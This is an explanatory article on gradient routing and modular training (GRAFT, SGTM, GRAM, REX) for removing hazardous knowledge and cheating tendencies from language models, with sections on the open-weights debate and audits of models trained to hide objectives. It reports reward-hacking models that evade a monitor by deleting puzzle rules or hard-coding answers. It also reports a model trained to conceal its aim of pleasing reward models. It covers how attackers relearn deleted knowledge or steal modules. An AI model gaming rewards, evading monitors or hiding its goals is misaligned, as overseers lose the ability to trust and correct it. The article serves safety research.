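Some capabilities overlap so much that it may be impossible to train them into separate parts of a model. A security researcher and a criminal hacker, for example, need many of the same skills. But if removing a capability damages the rest of the model, the developer can train what is left until it works properly again.

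Dispositions may be easier to separate, since the researcher and the hacker differ mainly in what they do with their skills. But unless the developer has enough well-labelled data, they can't simply retrain the network to repair it after deleting a part, because further training could change the agent's disposition again. The remaining parts therefore have to behave coherently straight away, and in general there is no guarantee that they will. A module that used to control the agent in some situations now controls it in all of them, including those it never learned to handle. The diamond expert coped because any grid has a sensible route to the diamond. But a large model might behave strangely in the situations that the deleted part used to handle, so an audit of the full model wouldn't apply to the model left after the deletion.

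They list other limits too. The results depend heavily on which data the developer routes, how large the assigned part is and how strong the masks are. Their language experiments routed one token at a time and ignored the context, so a harmful request phrased in innocent words would not have been routed. They also describe the grid as a simplistic and narrow setting.

### A tendency to cheat, in language models

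In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a language model about 30,000 times larger than the 273,000-parameter network on the grid. They studied reward hacking, or earning a reward in a way the developer didn't intend. Their method, GRAFT, is again designed for a trainer who can see only some of the bad behaviour.

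Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to submit its solution together with the program that checks it, so it could cheat by replacing the checker with one that always passes. A monitor caught this trick every time, but it always missed a second one, in which the model deleted the rule that it must use each number exactly once. When the researchers took away the reward for every attempt the monitor flagged, the model gave up the first trick and used the second in about 26% of its attempts, so a developer who trusted the monitor would have thought the model was honest.

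GRAFT adds two sets of neurons to the model and trains only those. Attempts that a monitor flags as cheating update one set, which the researchers later delete, and all other attempts update both. The monitor doesn't affect the reward, so training doesn't reward the model for evading it. With both sets on, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts. After the deletion, it cheated in 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before this training. It also solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles where cheating was impossible than it had before this training. Without routing, deleting the same neurons left the model cheating in about 22% of attempts.

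The experiments also show that deleting part of a network can harm its coherence, but that a developer can reduce the harm by switching that part off at times during training. Ward and colleagues did this regularly, running the model without the neurons they planned to delete on separate programming problems that offered no chance to cheat. Leaving this step out made no significant difference on the arithmetic puzzles. In six toy environments with a much smaller model, however, leaving out a similar step made performance after the deletion fall to almost nothing in two of them.

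After training, the model also cheated on a different set of programming problems. It did so in 39.6% of attempts with the deletable neurons on and 9.9% with them off, compared with 11.5% for the original model. With the neurons on, it mostly cheated by writing the expected answers directly into its solution, which its training puzzles didn't allow. An auditor with access to these neurons can therefore switch them on and off in new situations to see what the tendency to cheat would lead to, without reading any weights. But in four of five further tests, with prompts that looked less like the training ones, the neurons barely changed how often the model cheated.

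Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recordings of other models doing coding tasks. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When explicitly told to cheat, the resulting model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered recordings cheated on about 30%. They trained each model only once, and most of the methods they compared hardly differed when the prompt didn't tell the model to cheat.

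GRAFT can also fail. In some settings the model learned to cheat so consistently that it never produced an honest attempt to learn from. Skills the model needed for the task may also end up in the deleted neurons. If what those neurons learn from the cheating that the monitor detects doesn't extend to the cheating that it misses, the undetected cheating stays in the model.

This helps an attacker very little, because the published model lacks the part that stored the tendency to cheat on tests, and few people would want that tendency anyway. But if refusal were routed into its own part, anyone who downloaded the model could delete it as easily as the researchers deleted the cheating.

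### Three kinds of text

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) fixes a weakness in how the original method confines knowledge. Masking a neuron's output stops the neuron's incoming weights from learning, but not its outgoing weights, so unwanted knowledge can still get into the rest of the network. Masking also distorts the gradients of earlier layers. The paper's version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), calculates all the gradients normally and then sets them to zero for the weights that shouldn't learn.

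They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In every layer, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads. An automatic classifier sorted the articles, and the training then treated three kinds of text differently:

| Kind of text | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
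| Labelled as biology | Whole network | Biology part only |
| Unlabelled (a random 90% of the rest) | Whole network | All |
| Labelled as not biology (the other 10%) | Biology part switched off | Everything except the biology part |

The second kind relies on absorption, because articles on medicine or farming contain plenty of biology that the classifier didn't label. The third kind trains the network to work without the biology part.

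Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters. One removed only the biology articles, and the other also removed those on medicine, chemistry and earth science. To make the losses comparable, they converted each into a compute penalty. This penalty is one minus a compute ratio like that of Roland and colleagues, so a penalty of 99% corresponds to 1% of an ordinary model's training compute.

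| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on neighbouring subjects | Penalty on general knowledge | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter biology | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Filter biology and neighbours | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | about 5% | 92 million |

SGTM removed the most biology and kept more medicine and chemistry than the strict filter did, but it was slightly worse at general knowledge than an unfiltered model. Shilov and colleagues put this shortfall at 5% in one place and 6% in another. The gap between SGTM and the filters is larger, because filtering improves general knowledge by freeing up computing power for other text. A developer who chooses SGTM over filtering gives up roughly 15% to 20% of the training computation on general subjects.

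The last column shows how much biology text the researchers needed to bring a model back to the unfiltered model's level. RMU lost its protection after 13 million tokens, and SGTM after 92 million. If the dense model with RMU is the starting point, the attacker's ratio is 13 ÷ 92, or about 0.14, so the attack takes about seven times as much text. If the strict filter is the starting point, the ratio is 1. The 92 million tokens are about two thirds of all the biology in the Wikipedia data, so the attacker nearly has to teach the subject again. With a model this small, though, that takes only minutes of computing time.

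Part of SGTM's resistance came from the model being slightly worse overall. When Shilov and colleagues matched general ability by starting from less trained versions of the filtered models, SGTM did only about as well as the weaker filter. The SGTM model also regained biology knowledge faster in the early steps, and they infer that it had lost some of that knowledge only superficially.

Even before the biology part was deleted, the model had a penalty of 85% on biology with the settings used above. SGTM had therefore prevented the model from learning most of biology at all, rather than moving that knowledge into a separate part. An auditor who studied that part to see what the model knows about biology would find only limited knowledge. With looser masks, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after, so the removal was somewhat less thorough than filtering. GRAM and REX, which build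 on these methods, are designed to produce parts that are worth keeping as well as easy to withhold.

### Leakage, and why an empty module proves little

Absorption is never complete, and Shilov and colleagues measured how much gets past it. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, tried to remove the Spanish, and left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. They define leakage as

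leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) ÷ (unlabelled Spanish tokens in training)

In one run, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, its Spanish was as good as that of an ordinary model trained on the same English text and 965,000 Spanish tokens, which gives a leakage of about 0.007. For the largest bilingual model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when at most 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, since the model learns from every token the filter misses. Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million parameters to 64 million, but that range is too small to predict much about a frontier model.

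The same experiments give the most direct evidence for absorption. When the researchers fed text to a trained model without any masks, Spanish produced proportionally much larger gradients in the Spanish part than English did. The evidence from the rest of the network was less clear, because the gradients from the two languages were similar in size there. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. Ward and colleagues looked for the same separation in exploratory tests with GRAFT but didn't find it clearly. They suggest other explanations for their results, including that a model that already cheats in ways the monitor can see has little to gain from discovering new ways. Absorption is probably real for knowledge, but its role in tendencies is uncertain.

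An auditor may find that the developer deleted a module before release, or that the module stays inactive while the full model answers a question. Both findings are only about the module. The model may still have and use the knowledge the module was meant to hold, because some of it may have leaked into other parts of the model.

A small leakage can still amount to a lot of knowledge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer trains on ten billion tokens about pathogens, fails to label a fifth of them, and has a leakage of 0.01. The rest of the network then learns as much from the two billion unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 20 million. Shilov and colleagues warn that large models learn a lot from few examples. Leakage is also an average over a whole subject, so it doesn't show which passages the rest of the network learned from. This hardly matters for Spanish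 stories, but a few detailed documents about weapons could matter more than all the others combined.

An outside auditor can't calculate leakage either. To do so, Shilov and colleagues had to train a series of ordinary models with increasing amounts of Spanish for comparison, which requires the training data and a lot of computing power. An auditor who has only the finished weights has to test the rest of the network directly, for example with the short fine-tuning test that Roland and colleagues use. Another reason to test directly is that the autoencoder in the digit experiment could still represent low digits, even though it had never seen one and so had no leakage.

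A record of where training stored knowledge is still useful. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) used gradient masks to teach language models with one billion and seven billion parameters the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the weights that the masks covered, scattered individually through the network. They could then check whether unlearning methods changed the right weights. The leading methods stopped the models from giving out the details but were very imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks brought the details back. Given the correct locations, even a simple method erased the details thoroughly and withstood the attacks.

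These locations seem hard to find without the record of them. A classifier that looked for traces of the masked training in the weights scored 0.485, where guessing would score 0.438. The record therefore works rather like the small secret that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection to depend on, because a developer can give it to an auditor and withhold it from everyone else. However, keeping the record secret wouldn't protect a safeguard against fine-tuning.

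## GRAM and REX: hazardous knowledge in parts that can be withheld

Deleting part of a network is much easier than rebuilding it. An attacker can delete a removable safeguard with no training data and almost no computing power, but to recover knowledge that the developer has already deleted, an attacker must find suitable text and train the model on it. Removable parts therefore favor the attacker when they hold safeguards and the developer when they hold hazardous knowledge, which the developer can delete before anyone downloads the model. If the separation is imperfect, some of what the part did remains in the rest of the network after deletion. This partly protects a safeguard, but it also leaves an attacker who wants hazardous knowledge with less to retrain.

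Two methods from 2026 put hazardous knowledge into parts of a model that can be withheld. Roland and colleagues use GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) to train a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, by Jin, Ma and colleagues, proposes REX, which moves knowledge within a mixture of experts that has already been trained.

### A core and its modules

Most of the GRAM team works at AE Studio, a consultancy that funds alignment research, and they collaborated with the AI company Anthropic. They want one model to serve customers with different needs. A vetted biosecurity laboratory would get the model with advanced virology knowledge, and everyone else would get it without that knowledge. Data filtering can produce both versions, but each requires a separate training run.

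GRAM widens the MLP in every layer, which is the part that processes each token separately. The original MLP belongs to the core, along with everything else the subjects share, such as the attention layers. Beside it sit several small modules, one for each hazardous subject. There is no router. The layer simply adds up the outputs of the parts that are switched on:

output = E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + m_N E_N(x)

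E₁ is the core MLP, which always runs. Each m is 0 or 1, and whoever operates the model sets it. During training, the rules depend on the label of the text:

1. On general text, the core learns. Some of the time (20% in the main experiment), the program also switches on one module at random, and that module learns too.
2. On text labelled as virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from it, but the core learns only some of the time (50% in the main experiment).

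Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a stricter version of the second rule, which freezes the general-purpose weights whenever the model reads virology. In the main experiment, those weights still learned from about half of the virology text, so the separation can't come only from keeping hazardous text away from them. Absorption presumably helps too, since the general-purpose weights never have to predict labelled virology alone.

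### What a compute ratio measures

Roland and colleagues score almost everything with the compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. They record the ordinary model's error on a subject about 100 times during training and fit a curve to it:

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants that they fit for each subject. Turning the curve around gives the number of steps the ordinary model needed to reach any given error ℓ:

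s(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio is s(ℓ) for the model under test divided by s(ℓ) for the finished ordinary model.

Errors fall slowly in training, so a small difference in error makes a large difference in the ratio. With invented values of α = 0.1 and s₀ = 0, a model whose error is 5% higher than the ordinary model's has a ratio of 1.05^(−10), or about 0.61. A model with a ratio of 0.6 on virology may therefore still predict virology papers quite well.

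Zero is also an unrealistic target, because general text teaches a model a good deal about any subject. In a trial on two million children's stories, filtered models had an average ratio of 0.78 on topics they had never seen. A model trained with GRAM had a ratio of 0.77 on the same topics when their modules were off, and 0.95 on topics whose modules were on. One test story began with a boy hearing a strange whirring outside his home before dawn. The model continued it with a small glowing alien when the "alien encounters" module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

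In the story experiments, the settings that removed more of the labelled topics also lowered general performance. When the core never learned from those topics, their ratio after deletion was 0.69, but the ratio on general stories was only 0.90. When the core always learned from them, the ratios rose to 0.89 and 0.97, so deletion removed little. Without the random modules in the first rule, the core works well alone (0.98) but worse with a module attached (0.87). If a module is always attached during training, the core comes to depend on it, and its ratio alone drops to 0.79.

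### Virology, security, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The training data also included about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or proprietary code. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core MLP.

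Switching a module off left the model about as weak in that subject as a model that had never trained on it, and nearly as good as the ordinary model at everything else. Filtering took five training runs to produce five versions, while GRAM took one. The four modules can be switched on in any combination, which gives 16 possible versions. The virology module worked as well with all four on as it did alone, although training never used that combination.

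Roland and colleagues also fed the model single sentences to see which words it predicted worse after they deleted a module. In a sentence about herpes, these were mainly terms such as "latency" and "viral", while predictions of ordinary words hardly changed. An auditor could make the same comparison on any text, because the two versions of the model differ only in the module. With a dense model, the auditor would need a second training run to find out how it would behave without virology. The modular design avoids that second run, but only for subjects that the developer chose in advance, and none of the modules contains a goal.

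A simpler method did almost as well. It trains a core on general text only, freezes it, and then trains a separate adapter for each subject. The adapters are low-rank changes, like those SCALPEL uses to disable single abilities. They matched GRAM on removal but interfered with each other when several were on at once. Adapters are attractive to a developer who only wants to publish a model without the hazard, because the published core has never been trained on text labelled hazardous. A GRAM core has been trained on some of it, so the developer can only find out how little it kept by testing it.

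### When half the labels are missing

The adapters lose their advantage if the labels are incomplete, because the core then trains on every hazardous document that the labelling missed. Roland and colleagues tested this on a 400-million-parameter model by removing the labels from a random half of the training data. Filtering and the adapter method treated the unlabelled text as general text. GRAM switched on the core and all the modules for this text and trained them all.

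After deletion, the model's average compute ratio on the four subjects (lower is better) was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either of the other methods, but GRAM's general performance was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99). Developers of large models will never have perfect labels, so this result may be the best reason to prefer GRAM.

But real labelling errors aren't random. A virology classifier will catch textbook chapters and miss documents that use unusual vocabulary or mention a dangerous technique in passing. The modules learn what belongs to their subject from the labelled documents, so they may be least able to absorb the documents the classifier missed. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

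### How much text brings the knowledge back?

Roland and colleagues checked whether deletion lasts with their half-million-token fine-tuning test, going over the text up to 200 times and keeping the best result. GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. On the children's stories, where the attack was smaller, fine-tuning raised the ratio for deleted topics from 0.77 to 0.86 with GRAM and from 0.78 to 0.87 with filtering. It raised the ratio from 0.84 to 0.98 with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forbidden text.

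They then repeated the main experiment with models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. Larger models fell further behind the ordinary model on deleted subjects and recovered less when fine-tuned. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model's skill at predicting virology papers is mostly general skill with language, which deletion can't remove, whereas a large model also learns virology it could not have picked up elsewhere.

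The trend in recovery is less encouraging than it looks, because the attack used the same amount of text on every model while the training data grew. Half a million tokens is more than a fifth of the smallest model's training text on each subject, but only about 0.2% of the largest model's. An attacker targeting a larger model would presumably collect more text. The two largest sizes also had only one training run each. And the ratios are relative to an ordinary model of the same size, so a larger model is still better at the deleted subjects in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues point out.

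A fixed budget shows how far an attacker gets, but not how much training full recovery would take, so it doesn't give an attacker's ratio. Estimates of that amount differ enormously for filtering, which GRAM imitates. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medicine out of the training data of a billion-parameter model. Training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a short novel, was then enough for the model to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Shilov and colleagues needed 85 million tokens of biology to bring a much smaller filtered model back to the unfiltered level, and the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained resisted further training on about 300 million.

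These attackers had different targets. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, not on a collection of medical papers, so part of what their attacker had to teach was probably the style of such papers. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions about hazardous biology, which is closer to what a real attacker wants. Roland and colleagues put general scientific papers in the core's training data so that style would matter less. Even so, "as good as filtering" could mean very different levels of protection.

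Developers can also protect a model more than filtering alone does. Glarou and Jaggi trained a model on filtered text, but every 50 steps they added one step that made it worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. At a billion parameters, the attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. In their smallest model, the increase was only threefold. General performance hardly changed, though the model did somewhat worse on biology questions. A developer could try this on the core of a modular model, since the modules would keep the knowledge for the customers who need it.

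### Moving knowledge that is already there

GRAM has to be part of the training from the beginning, which rules it out for existing models. Jin and colleagues designed REX for models that have already learned the hazardous material and stored it all over the network. They tested it on three open mixtures of experts, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers of 256 experts and uses eight of them per token in each layer. The procedure has four steps:

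1. *Expand.* In each layer, find the eight experts that the router favours most on hazardous text compared with general text. Copy them, and scale down the originals, by half in the case of Qwen3.5 and biology.
2. *Relocate.* Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text may change only the copies, and general text may change only the original experts. On general text the copies are also unavailable, so the model has to manage without them.
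3. *Excise.* Delete the copies and their entries in the router.
4. *Clean up.* Apply RMU lightly to what is left.

During relocation, two extra terms in the training objective teach the router to keep the two kinds of text apart. The first looks at z, the average share of the router's weight that goes to the copies:

penalty on hazardous text = λₕ × max(0, τₕ − z)

penalty on general text = λₛ × max(0, z − τₛ)

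For Qwen3.5, τₕ is 0.75 and τₛ is 0.02. If the copies get 60% of the weight on hazardous text, the shortfall is 0.15, and with λₕ = 6 the penalty is 0.9. Once they get 75%, the penalty is zero.

This term controls only the total, and a copy can get into the top eight while receiving very little weight. The second term therefore applies to the ranking on general text:

penalty = max(0, δ − (s_K − h))

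Here h is the highest score the router gives any copy, and s_K is the lowest score among the original experts in the top eight. The penalty disappears only when every copy scores at least δ below s_K. In the three models, the copies' share of the router's weight on hazardous biology rose from 17–27% before relocation to 65–76% after it.

The name "relocation" is a little misleading for the best-known result. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including Qwen3.5 with biology, Jin and colleagues set the copies' learning rate to zero at this stage, so the copies learned nothing new. They kept the original experts' knowledge while it faded from the originals, and the router learned to send hazardous text to the copies.

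### What excision removed, and what fine-tuning brought back

The table shows percentage scores for Qwen3.5. WMDP-Bio is the biosecurity part of WMDP. The last three rows show the model's scores after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which Jin and colleagues had removed life-science material.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
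| Copies excised, no cleanup | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| Cleanup applied to the original, no excision | 41.6 | 81.8 |
| Copies excised, then cleanup | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| The same, with the copies put back | 80.8 | 80.1 |
| Cleanup only, then fine-tuned | 78.8 | 82.0 |
| Excised and cleaned up, then fine-tuned | 63.0 | 79.4 |
| Cleaned up, fine-tuned with the copies attached, then excised | 42.8 | 78.7 |

Excision followed by cleanup lowers the model's WMDP-Bio score from 83.2% to 32.4%, a better result than Jin and colleagues got on this model with any of the nine unlearning methods they tried, except one that wrecked it. But excision alone lowers the score only to 62.9%, which leaves about two thirds of the original margin above chance (25%). The rest of the drop comes from the cleanup, which uses RMU, a method that fine-tuning easily reverses.

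Jin and colleagues take the recovery to 80.8% as evidence that the copies store the hazardous knowledge. The copies do matter, since removing them from another of the models lowered the score to 64.3%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9%. However, the copies may also help by giving hazardous text a way around the cleanup, which changes only three early layers. With the copies back in place, most hazardous text avoids the experts that the cleanup disrupted, so the model can use whatever knowledge remains in the rest of the network.

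The paper's headline figure for durability is 42.8%, against 78.3% for ordinary RMU after the same fine-tuning. To get it, Jin and colleagues put the copies back, fine-tuned the complete model and then cut the copies out, so that any biology the model relearned could go into the copies and be removed with them. This result is useful to developers preparing a model for release, who can follow the same steps. On Intern-S2, another of the models, even this procedure ended at 55.0%.

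A downloader doesn't have the copies, so the experiment closest to their situation is the one in which a model was fine-tuned after excision. That model went back up to 63.0%, almost exactly where excision alone had left it. Intern-S2 did the same (64.6% after fine-tuning, 64.3% after excision alone). In both models, fine-tuning seems to have undone the cleanup and left only the benefit of the excision. Gemma 4, the third model, kept part of its cleanup and ended at 55.7%. Results were better for cybersecurity, where Qwen3.5 rose only from 28.2% to 35.9%, compared with 57.6% for the original model.

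This fine-tuning used ordinary data that deliberately excluded biology, so it didn't simulate an attacker, who would train on biology. Jin and colleagues also didn't fine-tune the final version again after its last excision. REX protects an existing model better than unlearning alone does, but there is no evidence that it protects nearly as well as filtering.

### What each kind of access gives

An *outside user* of a hosted model can't prompt it to reveal knowledge in a module the operator has switched off. This is stronger protection than a refusal, which a cleverly worded request may get past. Attackers would instead target the system that decides who gets which module, for example by stealing a vetted customer's login. If all customers share one copy of the weights, as the GRAM team intends, the public and virology versions differ by one number in the software, and a bug that set it wrongly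 could give everyone access to the virology module. An operator could load the modules only on separate servers for vetted customers, which would follow the principle of least privilege more strictly but lose some of the savings from sharing one copy.

A *downloader* gets only the core, as long as the developer deletes the modules instead of just switching them off. Withholding a module does the most good in this case, although the protection depends on how much of the hazardous knowledge the core kept.

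A thief who takes the complete model also learns which module holds the hazardous knowledge. That adds little, because someone who steals a dense model can ask it about virology once its refusals are gone. The module's small size is a bigger problem. In the 5-billion-parameter model, each module has about 351 million parameters and takes up roughly 0.7 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, against about 10 gigabytes for the core. If the developer has published the core, a thief needs only the module. In REX, putting the copies back immediately restored the score on hazardous biology to 80.8%. A developer who publishes a core should therefore guard the modules at least as carefully as it would guard a whole model.

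An *insider* may be able to set the switches or copy a module. Before training, an insider could also relabel some hazardous documents as general text, so that the core learns from them. Missing labels do less damage with GRAM than with filtering, but the test removed labels at random, whereas a saboteur would choose which ones to remove.

### Knowledge that won't separate

Removing hazardous knowledge with REX also damaged useful knowledge that overlaps with it, and the overall MMLU scores understate this damage. After the biology excision and cleanup, Qwen3.5's score on the ten biology and health subjects fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while its score on the remaining subjects fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. After the same procedure for cybersecurity, its score on four computer science subjects fell from 81.8% to 58.5%, but its overall score fell by less than two points because those subjects make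 up only 3% of the questions.

Medical students and programmers would notice the difference, even though the average hardly changes. GRAM's score for general performance is also an average, over web text, code and papers, so a loss confined to immunology, for instance, would barely affect it. Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predict text, not how well they do real tasks. They don't yet know how to teach a GRAM model to follow instructions, or whether doing so would make the hazardous knowledge less cleanly separated.

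A model may also regain what the developer removed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes how researchers could still elicit basic French from an early language model whose training data seemed to contain none. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a model trained without a dangerous capability may acquire it through tools such as online search. A strong model might work out missing steps from the general biology it still has.

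When Roland and colleagues posted their work on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can learn a withheld subject by reading about it. The reply was that the same question applies to filtering the training data, and both would still help. A model that has to read millions of tokens of virology before it can assist an attacker costs more to misuse, and the company hosting the model could notice what it is being given to read.

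The second part of that answer works only for hosted models. Nobody monitors the prompts people give a model they have downloaded, and O'Brien and colleagues found that a single relevant abstract in the prompt could largely make up for filtering on a given question. Having a model read supplied text also becomes cheaper as the price of computing falls. Withholding a module is therefore likely to protect best when the missing knowledge is hard to find and derive, such as unpublished laboratory experience, and worst when a good textbook would supply it.

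### The argument over open weights

GRAM is not used in any of Anthropic's production models, and Anthropic says "we're not sure it ever will be". Anthropic is cautious because nobody has tested the method at the scale of a leading model or in a real training pipeline, and because some capabilities may be impossible to separate. Roland and colleagues also expect putting it into production to take significant effort.

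The method nevertheless became part of a political argument within weeks of its publication. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, performed nearly as well as the leading American models. In a letter published by Microsoft (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies asked the US government not to restrict open weights, arguing that the country's leadership in AI depends on a strong open ecosystem. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, called Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

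Setting out Anthropic's position on 27 July, Amodei said that the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Open models may still be riskier than closed ones, because it is hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks, and calls modular training a promising way to make open models safer.

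Amodei agrees with much of the letter but rejects its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access to closed models, and the companies that signed the letter have a commercial interest in theirs. Still, Anthropic proposes to let tests decide, and a modular open model could pass them.

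Judd Rosenblatt of AE Studio has made bolder claims for GRAM. According to the company's newsletter, *GRAM momentum edition*, he argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that the United States should build the world's most capable open-weight model and strip out its dangerous capabilities before release. He wrote that a GRAM-trained model behaved as if it had never learned the dangerous information, and stayed that way when attackers tried to train it back in. That is roughly right for models of up to 5 billion parameters and an attack with half a million tokens, but it is a weak basis for a national strategy.

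The plan also assumes that attackers will choose models the way ordinary users do. Most people would probably choose the best free model and never miss the virology, but an attacker would pick a model that still had it, and only one developer would need to publish one. Amodei acknowledges a similar limit on testing, which would have to be global to work and so would need China to take part. If tests become mandatory, a modular model should be tested in the form people will download, after a serious attempt to train the missing knowledge back in.

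## Inspecting models that have no separable parts

Auditors would have less need for modules if they could already find what they are looking for in dense models. Researchers test this by training a model to have a hidden flaw, then asking people or AI agents to find it without telling them what it is. The auditors sometimes succeed, depending on what they can see, how the flaw got into the model and what they think to ask.

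### A model with a secret objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to seek high scores. Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second AI system that scores answers roughly as human raters would. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit. The only link between the 52 behaviours is the model's belief that reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it never to reveal this objective.

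Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been made. They had different levels of access to the model and its training data, and one team had no training data. After an initial period, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Every team succeeded except the one without training data.

The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the few training documents that described the errors. They could then read the full list of errors or ask the model for it. Their methods included chatting with the model, asking it to rate its own character and making it start an answer with what looked like a private note. Some also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features. With these, one researcher on the fastest team found the documents in 90 minutes. The researcher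 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and browsed the features that became active.

Anthropic later found that this did not require reading the model's activations, because searching the training data for text with a similar meaning to that sentence worked equally well. The autoencoder was more useful when the researchers started from a behaviour, such as the model adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching for text similar to the recipe only finds more recipes. But features for reward-model errors were active while the model wrote the recipe, and switching them on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

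A modular design could hardly have shortened a 90-minute audit by much. But the audit was unusually easy in one respect, because everything wrong with the model could be traced to a small set of documents, and a real flaw may have no such source. Modules might not help much with a real flaw either. A developer has to decide before training what goes into a module, and a hidden objective is usually unplanned. It would end up in a module only if it resembled something the developer had already labelled, as undetected cheating did in the GRAFT experiments.

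### Repeating the audit without the data

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated this audit with AI agents and a tool that translates activations into text. The tool consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, V, reads an activation h and describes it in words. The other, R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

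‖h − R(V(h))‖²

According to Anthropic, nobody can check a description of an activation directly because nobody knows what the activation really encodes, but a description that allows an accurate reconstruction of the activation must contain much of the same information. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The descriptions still contain false details. If a text mentions a historical dynasty, for example, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in the text. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

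Agents with this tool could identify the hidden objective without any training data, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Typically, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, translated its activations, and found the behavior described as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text didn't help. They had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The choice of layer also mattered. A translator trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the network produced no mention of reward models.

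Agents with access to all the training data did worse than agents who could search only the pretraining data, which contained the incriminating documents. The agents with full access expected the cause to lie in the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

This method improves an audit without changing the model. It requires the weights, so anyone who downloads the model could use it too, but they don't need it to remove refusals. Every improvement in auditing dense models lowers the auditor's ratio, because it reduces what modularity can add.

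### Which tools find hidden behaviour?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger sample than a single model, with 56 models made by training each of 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. The behaviours include flattery, scepticism about AI regulation and a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess to it, using one of two methods.

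An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and the table shows its results when it also had one other tool.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
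| Forcing the start of an answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. They need more control than a chat window offers, but no access to weights or activations. Tools that read or altered the model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, these tools did slightly worse than chatting alone. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points.

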